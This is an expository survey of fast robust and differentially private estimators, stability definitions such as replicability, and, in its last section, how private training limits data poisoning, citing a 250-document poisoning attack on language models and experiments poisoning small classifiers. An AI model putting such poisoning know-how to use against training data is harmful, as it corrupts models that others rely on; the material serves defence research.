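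The form of the robust estimator's accuracy proof rules this out. A sum-of-squares proof establishes an inequality by writing the difference between its two sides as squares multiplied by the given conditions. For example, w² = w implies that w = w² ≥ 0 and 1 − w = (1 − w)² ≥ 0, so w lies between 0 and 1. Every pseudoexpectation that passes the tests also gives w an average between 0 and 1, because it never gives a square a negative average.

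For normal data with identity covariance, there is a sum-of-squares proof that an imaginary dataset within ηn changes of the real sample has a mean within about η of the true mean. By the same reasoning, a candidate with a relaxed score of ηn must also be within about η of the true mean, so the accuracy argument for the generic conversion still holds with the relaxed score.

### Sampling from nested convex sets

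If the relaxed score were convex, the output density would be log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is concave. Such a density has no separate peaks, and known random walks can sample from it in polynomial time. *Efficient Mean Estimation with Pure Differential Privacy via a Sum-of-Squares Exponential Mechanism* (Hopkins, Kamath and Majid, 2021) used a convex score. That score restricts a count of records only on average, a weaker requirement than the condition Σw_i = n − t above.

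That weaker requirement would be too loose for the imaginary-dataset score. Suppose n = 10,000 and t = 100. A pseudoexpectation could describe a random dataset that equals the real one with 99 percent probability and otherwise consists entirely of new records centred 1,000 units away. This random dataset replaces 100 records on average but moves the average estimate by 10.

Hopkins and colleagues therefore require the count to be exact, and convexity fails as a result. Averaging a solution that replaces 100 records with one that replaces 300 gives a mixture that replaces 200 only on average. But the candidates with a score of at most t still form a convex set for every t, a property called quasi-convexity. The sets are nested, and the algorithm samples from them as follows:

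1. Estimate the volume V_t of the set for each level t, using a random walk inside it.
2. Choose a level with probability proportional to e^(−εt/2)(1 − e^(−ε/2))V_t.
3. Draw a candidate uniformly from the set at that level.

A candidate with score s belongs to every set from level s upwards. Apart from a small correction at the top level, its weights at those levels add up to e^(−εs/2), the weight the exponential mechanism assigns.

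A computer can only approximate the score. If many candidates had scores very close to a boundary between levels, a tiny numerical error could put a large region in the wrong set. Shifting all the levels by a random amount makes this very unlikely.

Even a very unlikely failure can violate pure privacy. Hopkins and colleagues therefore round the output to a fine grid and make the probability of failure smaller than that of the rarest grid point. Failures then change each output's probability by only a small factor. The running time depends on the logarithm of the failure probability, so it remains polynomial.

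### What the robust estimator must provide

The general theorem for pure privacy applies to any score with these properties, provided that the possible parameters form a bounded convex set:

- Changing one record changes the score by at most 1.
- The score is quasi-convex.
- A polynomial-time algorithm can compute the score to any desired precision.
- The robust algorithm can find a candidate with nearly the lowest score, surrounded by a small ball of candidates that score almost as well.

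The required number of records depends on how quickly the volumes V_t grow, as in the generic conversion. For approximate privacy, the theorem also limits this growth on every dataset the mechanism accepts, even unusual ones.

Sum-of-squares estimators can often meet these conditions because their search is already a convex program. Other fast robust estimators have no obvious quasi-convex score, so the efficient conversion, unlike the slow one, is not black-box.

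### Earlier polynomial-time algorithms

Before this conversion existed, researchers made particular robust algorithms private by changing their internal steps. *Robust and differentially private mean estimation* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2021) did this for filtering, a standard way to remove bad records that are not obvious outliers.

In 100 dimensions, a standard normal record lies about 10 units from the mean. Suppose an adversary replaces 1 percent of the records with points 10 units from the mean, all in one direction. No single replacement is unusually far from the mean, but together they shift the average by 0.1 and raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 2. A filter finds the direction with the largest variance, removes records that lie far out along it, and repeats until no direction has too much variance.

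Filtering is hard to make private because changing one record can alter which other records the filter removes. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, PRIME, releases only noisy statistics of the filtered set, then reruns the filter on the original data with those statistics as fixed settings. They prove that two neighbouring datasets remain neighbours after any number of filtering steps with the same settings, so each round needs only ordinary amounts of noise.

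A filter that checks one direction at a time may need about d rounds, and each round uses up some of the privacy budget. PRIME scores all directions together and needs only about (ln d)² rounds. For subgaussian data with known covariance, it reaches an error α close to the corrupted fraction with about

d/α² + d^1.5 ln(1/δ)/(αε)

records. Liu and colleagues also give an exponential-time algorithm whose second term grows like d instead of d^1.5. The extra √d in PRIME comes from finding high-variance directions privately, and they left open whether any fast algorithm could avoid it.

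PRIME's approach does not extend easily to an unknown covariance. Kothari and colleagues point out that the variance in one direction can be exponentially larger than in another, so there is no useful limit on what one record can do. They instead modify the convex program inside a robust estimator until its answer is stable on every dataset. Their method has two requirements:

- The estimator must produce a witness, a set of weights on the records under which the reweighted sample has the expected properties.
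- It must be possible to choose the weights by minimising a strongly convex function in polynomial time.

Strong convexity stops the solution from jumping when the objective changes slightly. For example, the x between 0 and 1 that minimises cx is 0 when c = 0.001 and 1 when c = −0.001. Adding x² makes the function strongly convex, and the minimiser then moves only from 0 to 0.0005.

The algorithm then adds noise shaped like the estimated covariance. Stability ensures that neighbouring datasets get similar noise, so the shape of the noise does not reveal any one record. Even for clean data, this was the first efficient private covariance estimator that needed no bound on the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance. But for a normal distribution it needs about d^8/η^4 records, ignoring ε, δ and logarithms. Its error in the mean is about η ln(1/δ)/ε, or 14 percent of a standard deviation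 when η = 1 percent, ε = 1 and δ = 10^-6.

Hopkins, Kamath and Majid studied mean estimation under pure differential privacy. Earlier fast algorithms clipped the records and added noise to their average. The clipping radius must be at least about √d, because ordinary records lie that far from the mean. With Laplace noise, achieving even constant error then takes about d^1.5/ε records. Gaussian noise reduces this to about d/ε but doesn't give pure privacy.

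Their algorithm, like the sparse-mean algorithm of Georgiev and Hopkins, moves towards the mean in rounds and scores each direction by how many records lie beyond a threshold. If the current estimate is far from the mean, at least 90 percent of the records lie beyond the threshold in the direction of the mean, and moving in any direction that scores at least 80 percent brings the estimate closer. Finding the best direction exactly seems about as hard as computing Tukey depth, which is NP-hard, so they relax the count to a semidefinite program.

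The program that computes the score has far more than d variables, but the mechanism samples only the d coordinates of the direction. If it also had to sample the program's other variables, it would need many more records.

For any distribution with variance at most 1 in every direction and a mean of length at most R, the algorithm needs about

d/(α²ε) + (d ln R)/ε

records at a constant failure probability. This is close to the best possible for such a broad class. If an adversary corrupts a fraction η of the records, the error grows by order √η.

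### Near-optimal sample sizes

The sum-of-squares conversion does better for normal data. Hopkins and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the mean of subgaussian data with identity covariance using as many records as the slow conversion needs, up to logarithmic factors and for a constant failure probability. This holds under both pure and approximate privacy. It removes the extra √d in PRIME, so the obstacle Liu and colleagues described applies to filtering, not to fast algorithms in general.

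To learn a whole normal distribution, the algorithm must estimate the covariance matrix, which has 5,050 separate entries when d = 100. The approximate version needs about

d²/α² + d²/(αε) + ln(1/δ)/ε

records to come within α in total variation distance. The pure version has extra terms (d² ln K)/ε and (d ln R)/ε instead of the last one, where the analyst knows that all variances lie between 1/K and K. Each of these algorithms tolerates a constant fraction η of corrupted records, at the cost of an additional error of about η.

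The best earlier bound for an efficient and robust algorithm was d^3.5 ln(1/δ)/(α³ε), from Ashtiani and Liaw and a second group. The table compares the leading terms for d = 100, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, omitting constants, logarithms and factors involving δ, R and K.

| Polynomial-time robust algorithm | Target | Leading terms | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | mean | d/α² + d^1.5/(αε) | 20,000 |
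| Hopkins, Kamath and Majid | mean | d/(α²ε) | 10,000 |
| Hopkins and colleagues | mean | d/α² + d/(αε) | 11,000 |
| Kothari and colleagues | normal distribution | d^8/α^4 | 10^20 |
| Best earlier bound | normal distribution | d^3.5/(α³ε) | 10^10 |
| Hopkins and colleagues | normal distribution | d²/α² + d²/(αε) | 1.1 million |

The three algorithms for the mean need similar numbers of records at ε = 1, but at ε = 0.1 the first two need about 100,000 and the third needs 20,000. For the whole distribution, the sampling term d²/α² accounts for a million of the 1.1 million records, so privacy adds only a tenth. An efficient algorithm without robustness had already achieved roughly this rate. Combining efficiency, privacy and robustness had required 10,000 times as many records, as the last two rows show.

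In *Privately Estimating a Gaussian*, Alabi, Kothari and colleagues (2022) independently reached the same dependence on d, with about d² records needed to estimate a normal distribution and about d to estimate its mean. Their approximate-DP algorithm improves on stabilised relaxations by using a different regularising function and a simpler way to release the covariance. According to Hopkins and colleagues, it needs more records by factors polynomial in 1/ε, 1/α and ln(1/δ).

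These algorithms also succeed with probability 1 − e^(−d) without needing substantially more records. Most earlier fast private estimators had larger failure probabilities. By a theorem of Georgiev and Hopkins, a private algorithm with such a small failure probability is automatically robust.

The mean estimator assumes that the covariance is exactly the identity, although an algorithm with unlimited time needs only the variance to be at most 1 in every direction. A fast algorithm without this assumption has been hard to find. It would improve on even the best known non-private robust estimators, which researchers have made considerable efforts to improve without success.

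The approach also covers regression. Anderson, Bakshi and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time*, used sum-of-squares methods for private linear regression.

### Fast estimators based on stability

An analyst who wants only the mean, in Mahalanobis distance, needs fewer records than it takes to estimate the whole covariance privately. Brown and colleagues showed this in 2021 with Tukey depth, but their algorithm took exponential time. In 2023, Brown, Hopkins and Smith, and independently Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi, found efficient algorithms that need a number of records nearly linear in d.

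Both algorithms rely on stable estimates of the mean and covariance, meaning that changing one record has little effect on them. Hopkins and colleagues note that this stability differs from their notion of robustness. Stability alone does not keep the estimates near the truth when an adversary controls a constant fraction of the data.

### A gap between fast and slow algorithms

For the mean of a normal distribution with known covariance, polynomial-time algorithms now match exponential-time ones up to logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues found that a gap reappears when the target is the sample's own average. Their paper, *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, studies estimation with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what is known about the mean before the analyst sees the data.

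Without privacy, the best estimate is the posterior mean, which shrinks the sample average towards the prior's centre. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/n in each coordinate, the posterior mean is half the sample average. A private algorithm that aims to match the posterior mean must therefore track the sample average closely. Being near the true mean is not enough, because the sample average differs from the true mean by about √(d/n).

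This leads to an odd problem in robust statistics: given a corrupted dataset, estimate the average that the clean sample had. The average is the standard example of a fragile statistic, but the conversion needs a robust estimator of it. Chen and colleagues construct one with sum-of-squares and convert it. With a constant failure probability, their private estimates differ from the posterior mean by about

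d/(εn) in exponential time, and d/(εn) + d^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2) n^(3/4)) in polynomial time.

With d = 100, n = 10,000 and ε = 1, these distances are 0.01 and about 0.04, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both are below the sampling error of 0.1. As n grows relative to d, the extra error becomes negligible, so the fast algorithm's mean squared error approaches that of the best non-private estimator.

The fast algorithm's additional term, 0.032 here, is the geometric mean of the slow algorithm's error and the sampling error. It never exceeds the larger of the two, which is why the gap is invisible when the target is the true mean.

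Chen and colleagues give evidence that no fast algorithm can remove the extra term when the failure probability is about e^(−d). They show that such an algorithm could be used to tell apart two distributions that low-degree polynomial tests cannot distinguish. As with sparse means, this does not rule out other kinds of algorithm or algorithms that fail more often. They find the gap surprising because such gaps usually come from sparsity or low-rank structure, and this problem has neither.

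A prior can also reduce the error that privacy adds. Suppose the prior is very wide in 10 of 100 directions and has variance 1/(100n) in the other 90. The analyst already knows the mean in those 90 directions more precisely than they could estimate it from the data. The slow algorithm's error then depends on an effective dimension of about 11 instead of d = 100, and falls from 0.01 to 0.0011.

For linear regression with normal inputs and a normal prior on the coefficients, Chen and colleagues obtain the same two rates in n, d and ε, and a similar lower bound for fast algorithms.

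### What has run on a computer

The sum-of-squares papers by Hopkins, Kamath and Majid, by Hopkins and colleagues, and by Chen and colleagues contain only theory. The size of the programs is a serious practical problem. With 11,000 records in 100 dimensions, the imaginary dataset alone has 1.1 million unknowns, and a table of the averages of their pairwise products would have about 600 billion entries. The sampler would have to solve such a program many times.

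PRIME needs much less computation, with a running time of about d³ + nd². Liu and colleagues tested it on simulated datasets of a million records. With 5 percent of the records corrupted, its error stayed constant as the dimension rose, while the error of a private mean without filtering kept growing. With 0.1 percent corrupted, both errors grew with the dimension, because most of PRIME's error came from sampling.

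The privacy settings in those two tests were very weak. At ε = 20, one person's record can change the probability of an output by a factor of 485 million. Setting δ = 0.01 alone would allow an algorithm to publish about 10,000 of the million records in full. A third test, in ten dimensions with 10 percent corruption, varied ε. PRIME stayed accurate until ε fell to about 0.05. Below that, noise dominated its error. This happened at a larger ε than for the simpler private mean because PRIME divides its privacy budget among many steps.

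Ramsay (2026), in *Computationally tractable robust differentially private mean estimation*, gives up some robustness for a simple algorithm, the balloon mean:

1. Start with a very large ball that contains the mean. Move every record outside the ball to its surface.
2. Average the records and add normal noise. This average becomes the new centre.
3. Grow a ball around the new centre until a noisy count shows that it contains a chosen share of the records, such as 90 percent.
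4. Repeat with the new ball. Four rounds were enough in the simulations.

The algorithm satisfies concentrated differential privacy. For n = 10,000 records in d = 100 dimensions, its main computation takes on the order of nd², or 10^8, basic operations, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second.

Ramsay compared it with three other private estimators on samples of 250 to 5,000 records in up to 128 dimensions. The privacy levels correspond to ε of roughly 0.75, 2.5 and 8.4 at δ = 10^-6. A version that shrank the ball to cover only half the records did best on heavy-tailed data and on normal data with outliers, and was still competitive on clean data. An estimator based on Huber's loss lost accuracy in high dimensions. The comparison did not include PRIME or other robust methods that offer only approximate privacy.

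The theory does not cover samples of this size. Its formula for the share of records to cover subtracts 16,384(d + 1)/n from 1, so in 100 dimensions the share is positive only with more than 1.65 million records. Ramsay describes these constants as very conservative. The theory also assumes a known covariance and an elliptical distribution.

For heavy-tailed data without corruption, the error bound is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Corruption can increase the error by as much as √(dη), which is probably √d times the necessary amount. With η = 1 percent and d = 100, the added error is 1 instead of 0.1. Ramsay attributes the loss to the design of the algorithm. An adversary can line up bad records in one direction at the same distance from the centre as ordinary records, so a ball that contains most of the data will contain the bad records too. Ramsay suggests adding a private filtering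 step, as in PRIME, to catch them.

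## Is algorithmic stability the common root?

An algorithm is stable if a limited change to its input changes its output only a little. Differential privacy, robustness and several definitions from learning theory all fit this loose description. They differ in how much of the input may change, how the change in output is measured, and which datasets they cover.

| Definition | Change to the input | What must stay close | Datasets covered |
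|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability | one record removed | the loss on every possible record | all |
| Differential privacy | one record replaced | the probabilities of outputs | all |
| Robustness | a fraction η replaced | the estimate and the true value | typical samples from an assumed family |
| Perfect generalisation | whole sample redrawn | the probabilities of outputs | typical samples from any distribution |
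| Replicability | whole sample redrawn, same random bits | the output itself, which must be identical | typical samples from any distribution |

### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, used stability to bound the gap between a learning algorithm's error on its training data and its error on new data. An algorithm has uniform stability u if removing any one record from any dataset changes the learned function's loss by at most u on every possible record. If losses lie between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − β the true error exceeds the training error by at most

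2u + (4nu + M)√(ln(1/β)/(2n)).

The bound is most useful when u shrinks like 1/n. Many regularised methods achieve this, including support vector machines, which minimise the average loss plus λ times the squared length of a weight vector. For inputs of length at most 1, u is at most 1/(2λn). With 10,000 examples and β = 5 percent, the gap is at most 0.037 for λ = 1 and 0.26 for λ = 0.1. (The training error here also partly counts correct answers close to the decision boundary.)

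The same proof shows that replacing one example moves the weight vector by at most 1/(λn), on every dataset. This is a bound on global sensitivity, so noise on that scale makes the weights private. It also means that, at λ = 1, an adversary who replaces 100 of the 10,000 examples can move the weights by at most 0.01. In this case a single stability bound yields generalisation, privacy and resistance to corruption, because the bounded inputs and the loss function limit each example's influence on the weights.

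Bousquet and Elisseeff consider only deterministic algorithms, which causes a problem in classification. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, u can only be 0 or 1, and u = 0 means the algorithm always returns the same classifier. They avoid the problem by measuring the loss on a real-valued score instead of the label.

### Why private algorithms generalise

Suppose an (ε,δ)-private algorithm A learns a function from n independent records, with losses between 0 and 1. Its expected training error is then close to its expected error on new data. The proof swaps one record:

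1. Take a record z from the sample S, draw a fresh record z′, and let S′ be S with z′ in place of z.
2. S and S′ are neighbours, so the expected loss of A(S) on z is at most e^ε times the expected loss of A(S′) on z, plus δ.
3. S′ is an ordinary sample that was drawn without z, so the expected loss of A(S′) on z is the expected error on new data.
4. Averaging over all records in S, the expected training error is at most e^ε times the expected error on new data, plus δ. Exchanging S and S′ gives the opposite inequality.

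The two expected errors therefore differ by at most e^ε − 1 + δ, which is about 0.105 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1 this bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing, but the inequality in step 4 is still useful. If the expected training error is 1 percent, the expected error on new data is at most about 2.7 percent.

Privacy also helps when an analyst chooses each question after seeing earlier answers from the same data, but uniform stability does not. Suppose an algorithm publishes the average of 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1, but hides the full dataset in the digits after the eighth decimal place. The hidden digits change any loss of the form |estimate − record| by at most about 10^-8, so the algorithm is still uniformly stable. But an analyst who reads them can ask what fraction of people have a value on the hidden list, which is 100 percent in the sample and practically zero in the population.

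Differential privacy rules this out because anything computed only from a private output is also private. A question that the analyst chooses after seeing private answers is therefore the output of a private algorithm. The swap argument then applies to the question, so its sample average and population average are close in expectation.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) established this connection and used it to answer exponentially many adaptively chosen questions. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) gave a simpler proof with the best possible dependence on the parameters, and showed that weaker ways of comparing output distributions, such as total variation distance, give weaker guarantees. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) explains that the designer only has to make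 a private algorithm accurate on the sample, and accuracy on the population follows.

### Replicability

A randomised algorithm is ρ-replicable if two runs on independent samples from the same distribution, using the same random bits, return exactly the same output with probability at least 1 − ρ. *Reproducibility in Learning* (Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the definition under the name "reproducibility", and later work renamed it to match standard usage. A research team could publish its random bits with its method so that another team can check the result on new data.

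For example, two teams each have 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 and want to estimate its mean. Their averages typically differ by about 0.011, so they almost never agree exactly. The teams could round their averages to a fixed grid, but if the true mean lies halfway between two grid points, each average is equally likely to round up or down, so the teams agree only half the time.

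Shifting the grid by a shared random amount fixes this. The rounded answers then differ only if a rounding boundary falls between the two averages. For a grid with spacing w, the probability of this is about 0.0113/w, or 11 percent at w = 0.1. Reducing it to 1 percent requires a spacing of 1.13, and rounding can then add an error of up to 0.56. More data brings the averages closer together, which allows a finer grid. Keeping the rounding error below α and the probability of different answers below ρ takes about 0.32/(α²ρ²) records, or 1.3 million for α = 0.05 and ρ = 1 percent. Without replicability, 400 records give a typical error of 0.05.

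Random bits are needed in more than this example. Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023), in *Replicability and stability in learning*, proved that replicable algorithms must be randomised except in trivial cases. They also studied global stability, the probability that two runs agree when they share no random bits. Its upper limit for any non-trivial task is 1/2, the same as for the fixed grid.

### Converting one guarantee into another

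Perfect generalisation lies between privacy and replicability. *Adaptive Learning with Robust Generalization Guarantees* (Cummings, Ligett and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for adaptive data analysis. An algorithm generalises perfectly if, for each data distribution, there is a fixed distribution that is (ε,δ)-close to the algorithm's output distribution on almost every sample. An observer could then infer from the population alone anything they could infer from the output. A one-way version limits only how much more likely an output can be than under the fixed distribution.

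In *Stability is Stable*, Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues (2023) showed how to convert algorithms between these definitions for any task of finding a good answer from independent draws. The table gives the number of records the converted algorithm needs when the original needs n, ignoring constants and logarithms other than ln(1/δ).

| From | To | Records needed | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| replicable | (ε,δ)-private | n ln(1/δ)/ε | none |
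| (ε,δ)-private | one-way perfectly generalising | n² | δ polynomially small in n |
| one-way perfectly generalising | replicable | n | finite set of outputs, possibly exponential time |
| replicable | perfectly generalising | n/ε² | none |

A replicable algorithm need not be private. If the 10,000 records lie between −10 and 10, one record can move their average by 0.002. With a random grid of spacing 1.13, the rounded average then satisfies approximate privacy at ε = 0 only if δ is at least about 0.0018, far above 1/n = 0.0001.

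An analyst can make a replicable algorithm private by running it on separate groups of records with the same random bits, then privately releasing the most common answer. This resembles Afzali and colleagues' method for learning distributions. Some random strings may work badly, so the full construction for replicable algorithms tries several.

The opposite direction requires more data because replicability must hold when the whole sample is redrawn. Group privacy alone would allow the privacy loss to grow to nε. But the records are independent, so their effects partly cancel and the loss is typically only about ε√n when ε is small. To reduce it further, the analyst can collect m records and run an algorithm with ε = 1 on a random n of them. This lowers ε to about n/m, so the loss from redrawing all m records is about (n/m)√m = n/√m. That loss is small only if m is well above n², so making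 an algorithm that needs 1,000 records replicable in this way takes more than a million.

The output distributions on two samples are now close, but replicability requires identical outputs. Correlated sampling uses shared random numbers, as Afzali and colleagues do, so that draws from similar distributions usually match. For this step, Bun and colleagues assume that only finitely many outputs are possible. *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms* (2023) gives a version that instead requires the records to come from a countable set.

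The quadratic increase in sample size is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose each record shows one flip of each of d coins, and the task is to estimate every coin's bias. About ln d records are enough without a stability requirement, but differential privacy raises this to about √d, and replicability to about d. For 10,000 coins, the numbers are roughly 9, 100 and 10,000, ignoring constants and other logarithms. But when learning from a finite class in which some function labels the data perfectly, a replicable algorithm can match the usual 1/α dependence of sample size on the error α.

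An analyst can also strengthen a privacy guarantee by converting a private algorithm with a weak δ into a replicable one, then converting that into a private one with a much smaller δ. The same conversions can protect a person who contributes many records, because each person's records form one group and changing all of them affects only one vote.

### A problem that is easy privately but not replicably

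Correlated sampling can take exponential time, and Bun and colleagues show that no general conversion can avoid this if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Their example uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a bit but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. They choose a scheme that also lets anyone turn an encrypted bit into a fresh, random encryption of the same bit. The data are encryptions of one unknown bit, and the task is to output any encryption of that bit.

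A private algorithm adds 1/ε encryptions of 0 and 1/ε encryptions of 1 to the data, picks one item at random and re-encrypts it. At ε = 0.1 with 10,000 records, it adds ten of each and outputs the wrong bit about once in a thousand runs. Changing one record alters the probability of either bit by a factor of at most 1.1, which is less than e^0.1.

A fast replicable algorithm for this task would break the encryption. An attacker with an encrypted bit could re-encrypt it many times to create a dataset. The attacker could then run the algorithm twice using the same random bits, once on this dataset and once on encryptions of 0. If the hidden bit is 0, both datasets have the same distribution and the outputs usually match. If it is 1, the outputs can match only when one of them is wrong. The attacker could therefore learn the bit by comparing the outputs, without the key.

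This separation requires some cryptographic assumption, because correlated sampling would be efficient if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) did not exist. The weakest assumption that suffices was still an open question in 2023.

### Dimension and random bits

Replicability becomes much more expensive than privacy in high dimensions. Hopkins, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2024), in *Replicability in High Dimensional Statistics*, proved that estimating a d-dimensional mean to within α in Euclidean distance takes about

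d²/(α²ρ²)

records, even for normal data. With d = 100, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, this is 100 million, ignoring constants. Private estimation with the same d and α takes about 11,000 at ε = 1 when the covariance is known.

The reason is geometric. For fixed random bits, a replicable estimator divides space into cells and returns the same answer for every sample average in a cell. Each cell must have a diameter of about α to keep the answer accurate. The averages of two samples of n records differ by about 1/√n in any given direction, so the chance that a boundary separates them is about 1/√n times the cells' surface area per unit of volume. That ratio is about d^1.5/α for cubes of diameter α and about d/α for the best cells, as it is for balls. Keeping the chance to at most ρ therefore takes about d³/(α²ρ²) records with cubes and d²/(α²ρ²) with the best cells.

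All known tilings with nearly minimal surface area take exponential time to use. The 1/ρ² factor is necessary in the worst case, but Hopkins and colleagues reduce it to 1/ρ on average by letting the algorithm determine how many records to draw. *On the Structure of Replicable Hypothesis Testers* (2025) improves replicable tests, including those for whether the mean of a high-dimensional normal distribution is zero. Replicable tests must give consistent answers even when the data fit neither hypothesis.

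In *The Role of Randomness in Stability*, Hopkins and Moran (2025) measured how many random bits stability requires. If the best deterministic algorithm for a task gives the same output on two fresh samples with probability p, then log₂(1/p) + log₂(1/ρ) bits, rounded up, are enough for ρ-replicability. For a one-dimensional mean, p can be 1/2, so eight bits are enough for ρ = 1 percent. Differential privacy needs at most about log₂(1/p) + log₂(1/ε) + log₂(1/δ) bits, plus a lower-order term. For the same mean, the three main terms total about 21 bits at ε = 1 and δ = 10^-6. The converse for privacy is weaker because it covers only algorithms with ε below about 1/√n.

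### Private learning and online learning

In online learning, examples arrive one at a time and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. The smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee is the Littlestone dimension of the class of possible labelling rules. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) defines this as the depth of the largest complete tree of examples in which each path fits some rule in the class. For binary labels, a class is privately learnable from random examples exactly when this dimension is finite, a result that Jung, Kim and Tewari (2020), in *On the Equivalence between Online and Private Learnability beyond Binary Classification*, credit to Alon and coauthors and to Bun and coauthors. The class of rules that label every real number above some cutoff as positive has infinite dimension, because an adversary can keep asking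 about the middle of the remaining interval and declare each prediction wrong. The proof that online learnability implies private learnability uses global stability, and Hopkins and Moran show that a bounded number of random bits is enough at each error level exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. Jung and colleagues extend the equivalence to more than two labels, but for regression they prove only that private learnability implies online learnability. Sanyal (2026), in *Private online learning and prediction for Littlestone classes*, proves that the mistakes of a learner that is both private and online can grow at least like (ln T)^(2/3) over T examples, up to a cap that depends on δ, whereas a system that releases only private predictions can keep its mistakes bounded for every T.

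### Does robustness belong with the others?

The median of 10,000 normal draws is robust, but it is not private without noise, and it is not replicable either. The medians of two fresh samples typically differ by about 0.014 and almost never coincide. Sharing random bits does not help, because the median uses none. The median also does not generalise perfectly, since each sample gives a different output with probability 1.

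Adding noise can fix the privacy problem without fixing the others. The private median at ε = 1 has noise of scale 0.0005, which is enough to hide the effect of one record. The medians of two samples typically differ by 28 times that amount, so the private median's output distributions on the two samples barely overlap.

Conversely, an algorithm that always outputs 0 meets every definition in the table except robustness. It is robust only if the true value is near 0. Even an accurate replicable estimator may not be robust. For example, the average rounded to a random grid is replicable for all distributions with variance at most 1, but one corrupted record can move it anywhere.

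Robustness implies a weak form of stability, since small corruptions of a typical sample move the estimate by at most 2α. In one dimension, replicability requires only accuracy on clean data, not this stability. If an estimator is within α of the truth on each of two fresh samples, its two estimates are within 2α of each other. Rounding both to the same randomly shifted grid with spacing 2α/ρ then makes them agree with probability at least 1 − ρ.

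*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) sorts definitions of stability into two families, by whether the reference output distribution may depend on the data distribution, and proves equivalences within each family. The abstract lists nine definitions, including differential privacy, replicability and perfect generalisation, but not robustness to corrupted data. Robustness is better understood as an accuracy guarantee that also gives some stability. Stability explains why private algorithms withstand about 1/ε bad records, but it doesn't explain how the median withstands thousands.

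## What does private training guarantee against poisoned training data?

Data poisoning means altering training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Private training limits the effect of a few altered records, because group privacy applies to any output, including a neural network. In practice, the guarantee can cover very few records. For VaultGemma, a private language model that Google released in 2025, it stops being meaningful at about a dozen altered text sequences, while a successful attack on ordinary models used 250 documents.

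### A limit on the attacker's success

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, measure an attack by a cost that is low when the attacker succeeds. The cost could be the squared distance between the trained model and one the attacker prefers, or the model's loss on examples that carry the attacker's chosen labels. Let J(S) be the expected cost after training on dataset S. If the cost is never negative and training is ε-DP, then for every dataset S′ that differs from S in at most k records,

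J(S′) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(S).

In the proof, the expected cost is the area under the curve that gives, for each a ≥ 0, the probability that the cost exceeds a. By group privacy, altering k records can lower each probability by a factor of at most e^(kε), so the expected cost also falls by at most that factor.

At ε = 0.1, altering ten records cannot lower the expected cost below 37 percent of its value on clean data. An attacker must alter at least 7 records to halve the expected cost and at least 24 to cut it to a tenth. If the attacker instead wants the model to do badly on certain examples, the same argument shows that altering k records can multiply the expected loss on those examples by at most e^(kε).

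Approximate privacy gives a weaker bound, and only when the cost has a maximum. Under pure privacy, no number of altered records can reduce a positive expected cost to zero, but the bound for approximate privacy falls to zero once enough records are altered. If the clean expected cost is half the maximum, this happens at 109 records for ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^-6.

Ma and colleagues also attacked private logistic and ridge regression, using gradient descent to choose the alterations. In one test, the attacker tried to move a model trained on 317 artificial records toward a chosen target. The attacker's expected cost was 3.43 with 10 altered records and 1.20 with all 317 altered. At ε = 0.1, the theorem would allow 317 altered records to reduce the cost on clean data by a factor of up to about 6 · 10^13, so the attack fell far short of the bound.

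On medical records of 310 patients, also at ε = 0.1, the attacker tried to make the model classify a small cluster of abnormal spines as normal. Changing up to 100 records brought the average loss on the attacker's labels below 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both labels equal probability. On 1,598 wine samples at ε = 1, changing 100 records substantially raised the predicted quality of a poor wine.

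The attacks grew stronger with more altered records and with larger ε, as the theorem allows. Ma and colleagues give two possible reasons for the remaining gap between attack and bound: the bound uses only the privacy guarantee, not the details of how the learner works, and a better attack might exist.

### Does the guarantee or the clipping protect the model?

The theorem compares a private model trained on poisoned data with a private model trained on clean data. An analyst choosing a defence also needs to know whether the private model does better than an ordinary one. *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* (Oprea and Jagielski, 2021) made that comparison for models that distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s. The attacker tried to make the model misclassify one chosen image by replacing five training examples with wrongly labelled ones.

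Their vulnerability score is 0 if the defended model, trained on poisoned data, has the same loss on the chosen image as an ordinary model trained on clean data, and 1 if the defence makes no difference. They tested objective perturbation, which makes logistic regression private by adding a random term to the function that training minimises. They also tested gradient clipping without the noise that DP-SGD adds.

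| Training method | Accuracy | Accuracy without the defence | Median vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective perturbation, ε = 2 | 97.2% | 100% | 9.2 |
| Objective perturbation, ε = 1 | 94.9% | 100% | 16.5 |
| Objective perturbation, ε = 0.5 | 91.4% | 100% | 27.3 |
| Clipping at 0.4, no noise | 95.3% | 95.7% | 0.94 |
| Clipping at 0.2, no noise | 94.7% | 95.7% | 0.24 |
| Clipping at 0.1, no noise | 93.0% | 95.7% | 1.95 |
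| Clipping at 0.05, no noise | 88.0% | 95.7% | 5.67 |

Stronger privacy made the models more vulnerable by this score. The score also counts the loss that privacy noise causes on clean data, so this result does not contradict the theorem. Even if poison barely changes a private model's prediction for an image, the model can still score badly because that prediction was already uncertain. Oprea and Jagielski defend the score by arguing that a misclassified point is equally harmful whether poison or noise caused the mistake. They also found that the images easiest to poison were those that private models most often got wrong anyway, with a correlation of −0.83 between the damage from poisoning and the private models' accuracy.

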